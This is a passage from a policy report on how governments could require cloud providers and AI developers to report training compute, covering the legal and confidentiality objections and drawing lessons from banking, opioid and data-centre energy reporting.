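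Lu argues that Apple's objection would also work for cloud companies. Courts have held that code can be speech, and a company that promises its customers privacy would have to write code that breaks the promise. This is the least certain part of the article, because the two main rulings Lu relies on protected academics who wanted to publish encryption code, and the court that issued one of them later withdrew it. A tool that a company uses only inside its own data centres expresses much less. Lu argues more convincingly that a way round encryption would expose every customer to catch a few, who could still encrypt their data themselves before uploading it.

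### The cloud companies' objections

Many companies objected to the January 2024 proposal for practical reasons. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, gave one of the most detailed responses.

The coalition's first complaint was that nobody could tell whom the rule covered. Commerce defined the covered services as ones that let customers run software that is "not predefined", but didn't say what that meant. The coalition feared that this could include blogging sites and online photo storage. Commerce's lowest estimate was that 25 companies would have to comply, but the industry category the coalition thought fitted best contained more than 17,000 firms. Because fines could reach $250,000 per violation, cautious companies would probably check every customer.

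The cost estimates were just as far apart. Commerce expected an identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took one to seven months. One coalition member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system.

These figures are a good argument against checking every customer, but a weak one against checking the largest. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $43 million, and even a $4,500 review would add only about 0.01 per cent to that. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) replies to the industry that the reports on AI training would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies. That answers the coalition's worry about the AI reports,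 but not about the identity checks, which had no threshold.

The coalition also argued that no evidence showed the checks would work. A presidential advisory committee had concluded in 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might increase the trade in stolen identities. The committee was not considering frontier developers, but the coalition was right that Commerce had not measured any benefit. Nobody has been able to measure one since, because the rule never took effect.

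Another objection, that providers have no means of knowing whether a customer is training an AI model, is overstated. Heim and colleagues found that providers can learn a good deal from information they mostly already have. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, says in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) that a customer with 20,000 linked H100s is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". Providers have a much better case when they say they can't tell what the finished model will be able to do.

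The coalition wanted "safe harbours", steps that would automatically count as compliance. Some are sensible, such as exempting cheap services for the mass market. Others would make the rule almost useless. One would let a provider treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as American, although the coalition itself points out that attackers can easily disguise their location. Another would let providers rely on the customer's word about whether it was training a reportable model.

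The coalition also questioned Commerce's legal authority. The proposal relied on an emergency-powers law that covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but in practice the identity checks would have applied to Americans too. Commerce also planned to publish the definition of a reportable model without first consulting the public. Allison and Triolo add that if the government used these emergency powers too broadly, a court challenge might weaken the US sanctions system, which depends on the same law. Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a statute specifically for compute reports.

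### Foreign customers and European data protection

Like some of the companies that Commerce consulted in 2021, the coalition warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, but it gave no figures. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans put privacy and trade secrets at risk and could "reinforce American dominance".

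The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people. It would apply to the names, home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners, but normally not to the company's chip-hours. Allison and Triolo expect that identity checks could give privacy campaigners a new reason to challenge the legal basis for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements for these transfers, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance.

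Under one proposal, developers would report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would confirm that a foreign customer had filed its report, but would not routinely pass on the details. A French developer's information would reach the US government only under terms that France had agreed to. The weakness is that a government might be lenient with its own national champion.

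### What a rival or a spy could learn

Compute figures can reveal a company's plans. Suppose a rival learned that a start-up had used 3 × 10^25 operations to train one model. If the start-up followed a common rule of thumb and used 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have about 500 billion parameters. With 100 tokens per parameter, it would have about 220 billion. The dates of the training run would probably be more useful, because a rival who knew when it would end could time its own product launch. A spy trying to steal the finished model would also want to know which data centre held it.

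Detailed, recent figures about particular projects are dangerous to disclose. Total computing capacity is less sensitive, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of it for the largest developers.

A rival would see some of these figures before the government did. Fist asks whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud company to track the models it is developing, when the two often compete. Resellers similarly worry about giving customer lists to their suppliers. Customers and resellers could avoid this by sending sensitive answers straight to the regulator, while the cloud company reported only what appeared on its bills.

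Publishing only totals protects companies if each total combines enough of them. If a region has two large customers and the government publishes a total of 100,000 chips, the customer with 60,000 can work out that the other has 40,000. The government would have to merge such a region with others or withhold the figure. Publishing a year late would make most figures harmless, because the models being trained at the time would already be on sale or out of date. But the regulator needs the data promptly, so a delay in publishing would not protect it from anyone who hacks the regulator's computers.

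The law could forbid officials to publish that copy or use it for unrelated purposes, and could punish leaks. The government would also have a financial reason to be careful, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep secret. None of this would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it, but the regulator could limit the damage by storing customers' names separately from their usage, deleting old records and leaving the most detailed records with providers until investigators needed them.

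California's SB 27 would instead make developers publish their compute allocation every month. Developers would probably challenge this with the arguments from xAI's case against California's training-data law. Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the case is worth watching for that reason in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. xAI told the court that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. PPC Land explains that this claim failed at the first stage because xAI did not say specifically enough which secrets it would lose. A developer could be much more specific about a monthly figure for research compute. Defenders of publication would answer that the public also has an interest in the information. Knight Institute's *xAI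 v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the training-data law, argues that such laws break the companies' monopoly on knowledge about their systems.

### Three requests a regulator might make

If a regulator asked cloud companies for each customer's total chip-hours every six months, the request would probably survive a legal challenge. The figures are factual, providers already need them for billing, and the third-party doctrine still appears to cover them. The main risk comes from the Airbnb ruling, so the regulator should ask only about customers above a threshold, keep the answers confidential and let providers object before the deadline.

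How courts would treat a request for the type of each large workload is harder to predict. A provider could safely pass on the customer's own statement that it was training a model. If the provider had to infer the type itself, it would sometimes be wrong, and a court might not accept its answer as "purely factual". A provider that had to install new monitoring equipment might also become the government's agent. Customers could cite a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court held that police who measured the heat coming from a house had searched it. That ruling depended heavily on the special protection of the home, so it would help a data centre's customer much less. The request would probably survive a legal challenge if it used broad categories, such as training and inference, and relied on measurements that providers already take. It would face serious legal difficulty if providers also had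 to say which workloads were dangerous.

A routine demand for training data would probably fail. The data belong to the customer, and the provider often can't read them. Asking for small samples would not solve this, because the majority in *Chatrie* held that a search is a search however little the government takes. Bernabei and colleagues suggest, as a limited alternative to collecting training data, that chips could record snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors. Similar objections apply to this, and the weights are usually the most valuable thing a developer owns.

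Investigators could still get training data in a particular case. If they had evidence of a crime, they could ask a judge for a warrant describing the files they wanted. An agency with the necessary powers could also order the developer to produce specific records, provided the developer could first contest the order in court. If the data were encrypted, the order would have to go to the developer, because only the developer would have the key.

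## How reported data has led to new rules in banking, medicines and energy

A regulator with the legal power to collect compute reports still has to use them to write better rules, and no government has collected such reports for long enough to show whether this works. Banks and drug companies have filed comparable reports for decades, and European data centres have reported their energy use since 2024. Officials in these fields have sometimes used the data to write new rules, but more often they have collected it for years without changing anything.

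### Cash reports and suspicion reports

American banks, casinos and other financial businesses send the US Treasury two main kinds of report. They file a currency transaction report on anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. They file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a possible crime, and the usual minimum for banks is $5,000. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) keeps both in a database that police and other agencies can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in that year.

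The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied about 167 million of the cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them in FinCEN's main search system. Many agencies also use internal copies of the database, but even with most of these included, they opened fewer than 3 per cent of the reports during 2023.

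The number of reports opened is only a rough measure of use. It includes all 5,000 reports that an investigator downloads at once, but leaves out any that are read only as summaries on the results page. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 per cent of agencies called cash reports important to their work. But 90 per cent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent said they could have done so just as efficiently.

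Suspicious activity reports are also much more likely than cash reports to start a case. In 2025, 11.7 per cent of the investigations that US tax-crime investigators opened began with a financial report. Of these, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 per cent with a cash report. Businesses file about 4.5 times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports, so each suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start an investigation.

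Cash reports are also useful indirectly, because criminals who know about the $10,000 reporting threshold split their deposits to stay below it. Banks must report this splitting, called structuring, as suspicious. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of it each year from 2019 to 2023. A compute threshold could likewise expose users who split their computing to stay below it, but only if providers had to report the splitting and someone combined their records.

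Reports on the largest compute customers would be far fewer than bank reports, so a small team could read them all. But investigators of compute misuse have only a few known cases to learn from, while police have decades of money-laundering convictions.

### Why the $10,000 line has not moved

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that a threshold at that level would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

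Investigators fear that raising the reporting threshold would lose them evidence. The IRS, the US tax agency, gives the median amounts in the cash reports that its criminal investigators used as $12,000 to $12,543, so a threshold of $72,880 would remove most of them. But in 2020 GAO cited a FinCEN analysis which found that a $20,000 threshold would have cut banks' cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018, so the typical report, used or unused, concerns a sum not far above $10,000. The medians therefore do not show that small transactions are especially useful, which weakens the argument against raising the threshold.

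FinCEN could settle the matter by checking how often reports in each price band contribute to a case. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals for cash reports, and that only an estimated 13 per cent of agencies tracked their own use of the reports.

Congress ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022. In July 2024, GAO found the review unfinished, which officials blamed on competing priorities. FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that the Treasury might raise the threshold, but had left this out of a related proposal to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). The proposal would reduce banks' paperwork, according to FinCEN. In September, the Treasury was still considering higher thresholds (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

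FinCEN has been just as slow with a plan to collect more data. In November 2026 it withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for keeping records of international transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### From temporary orders to a national rule on home purchases

Home purchases by companies show how reported data can lead to a new rule. A company that buys a home without a mortgage can avoid a bank's identity checks and hide its owner's name. In January 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, which insure buyers against disputes over ownership, to find out who owned the companies making these purchases and report the names. The first orders applied only to homes above $3 million in Manhattan and above $1 million in Miami-Dade County.

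The law limits such orders to 180 days, so FinCEN had to keep renewing them. It used the renewals to add cities and lower the minimum price, which was $300,000 in most places from late 2018.

FinCEN compared the names with its database of suspicious activity reports. In 2017 it announced that about 30 per cent of the reported purchases involved someone who was already the subject of such a report. For 2017 to early 2024, it put the share at about 42 per cent. These figures are suggestive, but businesses file millions of these reports, and each records only a suspicion. To show that the purchases were unusually risky, FinCEN would have needed the same figure for similar buyers who bought homes in their own names.

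In August 2024 FinCEN turned the orders into a permanent national rule with no minimum price. It covered homes that companies and trusts acquired without a mortgage, but not transfers made directly to individuals. The rule was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but FinCEN postponed reporting to 1 March 2026, ten years after the first orders began.

Reporting was in force for less than three weeks. On 19 March a federal court in Texas struck down the rule nationwide, and FinCEN appealed on 11 May (Raymond and Graham, 2026). According to the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, the court held that FinCEN could require reports only on "suspicious" transactions and had not justified treating every purchase of this kind as suspicious. By FinCEN's own figures, most purchases under its temporary orders involved nobody named in a suspicious activity report. Another district court had upheld the same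 rule earlier in the year (Cranfill Sumner, 2026), so the outcome of the appeal is uncertain.

FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Filing Resources* says that businesses need not file reports while the court's order stands. According to Adams and Reese, FinCEN has promised not to ask for the missing reports later if it wins, so its record of these purchases will have a permanent gap.

A compute regulator could copy the method by ordering the ten largest providers to report for six months, setting the threshold deliberately low, and seeing which customers appeared before writing a permanent rule. The Texas ruling shows that the permanent rule would need a law that clearly allows reports on a whole class of customers, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. Temporary orders carry legal risks too. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs* reports that in July 2026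 an appeals court upheld a temporary block on extra reporting by cash businesses near the Mexican border.

FinCEN reached its main finding about home purchases by looking up each buyer in the decades of suspicious activity reports it already had. A compute regulator could check new names against sanctions and export-control lists, but it would have no earlier reports of suspicious activity to search.

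### Opioid shipments

The US Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) ARCOS database is a closer equivalent of a chip registry. About 1,100 manufacturers and distributors use it to report their shipments of the most tightly controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers such as oxycodone. The DEA also sets a yearly limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. More than 300,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 2000 and 2017, while the agency had both the shipment data and the power to limit production.

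The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the agency had responded slowly and used its data poorly. Some companies reported shipments monthly and others quarterly, and the DEA often had to wait a full year before it could analyse the complete data. An official said that he could not prepare the 2017 data for investigators until 2018, and that problems emerging in 2018 would not show up until 2019. The data also lacked nine opioid compounds because the reporting rules did not cover them.

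The DEA had a second database, for suspicious orders. Federal rules required about 1,400 companies to tell the DEA about orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, but the database held reports from only eight of them, all of which had special agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. The others sent their reports to local offices, whose staff had no access to the database until 2017, nine years after the agency created it. When the inspectors asked several of these offices for the reports, staff could not find them.

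Better data alone would not have been enough. The DEA knew from its own production limits that demand was growing fast, yet it raised its limit for oxycodone more than fourfold between 2002 and 2013. It made its first large cut, of 25 per cent, in 2017. The number of emergency orders it issued, which immediately stop a company or doctor from handling controlled drugs, also fell from 59 in 2011 to five in 2015. This was partly because a judge had criticised the agency's evidence and partly because a large operation in Florida had ended.

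DEA headquarters also gave local offices such strict annual inspection plans that investigators had little time to pursue companies they suspected. The agency made the plans more flexible in 2018. A compute regulator could make the same mistake by filling its inspectors' whole year with scheduled audits.

In October 2018, Congress defined a suspicious order in law. GAO then urged the DEA to use algorithms to look for unusual patterns in its shipment data, and in February 2021 the Justice Department introduced a system that shows regional trends and outliers.

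For compute, delays would matter even more. Suppose a developer splits a training run between two providers from January to March. If one provider reports in April and the other in July, nobody can add the two parts together until July, more than three months after the run ended. A single reporting date for all providers would remove most of the delay and place little burden on them.

The comparison with compute is limited in two ways. An analyst can compare the pills shipped to a town with its population, and can count overdose deaths to see whether a rule is working. Nobody knows how much compute a company ought to need, and there is no equivalent count of harm from its misuse. However, old compute reports are easier to check, because chips last for years and an inspector can still count them, whereas pills are gone once people take them.

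### Energy reports from data centres

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts to report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power. The European Commission defined these measurements in a regulation in March 2024, six months before the first reports were due. It publishes only combined figures, not those of individual sites.

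The directive also required the Commission to assess the data by May 2025 and, if appropriate, to propose further rules such as minimum performance standards. During 2025 the Commission was preparing a rating scheme to let people compare data centres, and was considering minimum standards.

The United States has no comparable national requirement. H.R. 9183, a bill that Representative Don Beyer introduced in June 2026, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects every year. That threshold is about 100 times Europe's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency would receive the reports and publish everything except confidential business information. The agency could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late. The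 bill would also order a one-year study and have the government's standards institute bring together companies, local governments and others to agree on measurements. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The new bill has not become law, sets no amount for the fines and provides no extra money for the work.

These reports could help a compute audit, although they serve a different purpose. At Parshall's figure of 26 kilowatts for 16 H100s, a 50-megawatt site could run about 31,000 H100s and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 95 days. A list of reporting sites would therefore include most of the places where a developer could do such a run within about three months without splitting it between sites, but it would not show who was using the chips.

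Energy differs from compute in that the electricity company has its own meter, so an operator gains little by lying about its total consumption. Each extra megawatt-hour from a coal plant also causes about as much pollution as the last, whereas the harm from an extra 10^24 operations depends on whether they produce a dangerous model or a slightly better translation service.

### What has to happen between the report and the rule

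Everyone who files a report has to count the same thing. The cash rule requires banks to add up related transactions, but GAO found that banks interpret this requirement differently. One large bank recorded the identity of anyone handling as little as $500, while three others recorded it only above $10,000. A compute regulator would have to decide in advance which number format to assume, whether failed training runs count, and whether the owner or the renter reports a cluster.

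Someone then has to combine the reports, but this does not always require a central collection of every customer's details. When investigators have credible evidence against a person or company, FinCEN can send the name to financial institutions across the country and ask whether they hold a matching account. In 2025 it asked nearly 14,000 institutions about 6,883 names and received 64,259 matches, an average of more than nine per name. A compute regulator could ask its ten or so largest providers the same question and quickly find all of a suspect's rentals. This method would miss customers nobody yet suspected, so the regulator would still need some routine reports.

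Those who file reports need to hear what analysts learn from them. On 28 August 2025, FinCEN published an analysis of five years of bank reports on Chinese money-laundering networks, and an advisory telling banks how Mexican criminal groups use these networks. Banks can then look for the same patterns, and their new reports improve the next analysis. Similarly, if a compute regulator noticed that several new companies with one owner had rented similar clusters in the same month, it could tell providers to watch for this. A public warning would also show evaders what to avoid, so the regulator might prefer private briefings like those FinCEN holds for selected banks.

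Published totals let outsiders see whether the system is worth its cost. A compute regulator could publish the number of customers in each size band, the total chip-hours and the number of reports that led to an inspection. Researchers could compare the totals with their own estimates of the industry's capacity. FinCEN publishes how many reports it receives, but GAO had to gather data from several agencies to find out that few of the cash reports were opened.

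The Treasury missed its deadline for reviewing the rules by years without consequence, so a review deadline is not enough by itself. The orders on home purchases worked better because they expired after 180 days. FinCEN had to decide twice a year whether to keep them, and it changed them several times. A compute threshold could likewise expire after a year or two unless officials renewed or revised it.

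### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

This estimate measures the price of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their prices. A training threshold depends instead on the number of operations needed to build a model with a given ability, which has probably fallen more slowly. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues found that this number halved about every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies both rates to an ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train.

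| Time from now | Operations needed if they halve every eight months | Operations needed if they fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.25 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Three years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Even at the slower rate, a developer could train an equally capable model below the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about two years and three months. At the faster rate, a developer could do so after less than a year.

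Inflation makes the $10,000 reporting threshold cover more and more ordinary transactions. A compute threshold similarly covers more routine training runs as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, but it also misses more systems with worrying abilities as better methods let developers build them with less compute. Raising the threshold would miss even more of those systems, while lowering it would cover even more routine runs.

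Egan and Heim recommended in 2023 that the government reassess the threshold periodically, in consultation with industry, to keep up with more efficient training and wider changes in society. Under EU law, the Commission has some of this flexibility. It can amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it.

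A regulator can't choose the threshold for full reports from compute data alone, because the data contain no information about what the models can do. Suppose the reports show 40 customers above 10^25 operations and another 400 between 10^24 and 10^25. If tests of models from the lower group find no dangerous abilities, the regulator could ask those 400 customers for only a name and a yearly total. If several of the models are dangerous, it could extend the full report to the whole group or to a particular kind of model, such as those trained on biological data. Having two levels of report would also let the regulator set one threshold for who must report and another for who must report in full.

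### Dropping reports that nobody uses

The form for a cash report has 57 fields. FinCEN added some of them, including the customer's gender and an industry code, after investigators said they would be useful. GAO later estimated that about 60 per cent of agencies rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75 per cent rarely or never used the industry code. Banks still filled in the gender field on 77 per cent of forms. A compute regulator should therefore record which answers its analysts use. If nearly every customer describes its purpose as "AI research", for example, the regulator could drop the question or offer more precise choices.

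The reports that agencies open most often are not necessarily the most useful, though. In 2023 agencies opened 52 per cent of the cash reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3 per cent of all cash reports. A report with more names matches more searches, and investigators complained that these long reports were hard to understand.

Differences between industries are probably a better guide. In 2023, agencies opened nearly 10 per cent of recent cash reports from money-transfer companies and similar businesses, but less than 3 per cent of those from banks. They opened only 1.5 per cent of the reports that named petrol stations. FinCEN already lets banks exempt some low-risk customers, but large banks rarely do so because proving that a customer qualifies costs more and is legally riskier than filing the report. A compute regulator could avoid this problem by granting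 exemptions itself, for instance to a university whose reports it has not questioned for three years.

Abolishing a report because another agency collects the same information is also risky, because that agency may stop collecting it. In 2007 the DEA closed a database in which medical examiners recorded deaths from new drugs, after the health department argued that its own system held the same data. The health department closed that system in 2011 and did not announce plans to bring it back until 2019. In the meantime the DEA had neither source, while overdose deaths were rising. A compute regulator that relied on energy reports for its list of large data centres would need a legal guarantee that those reports would continue.
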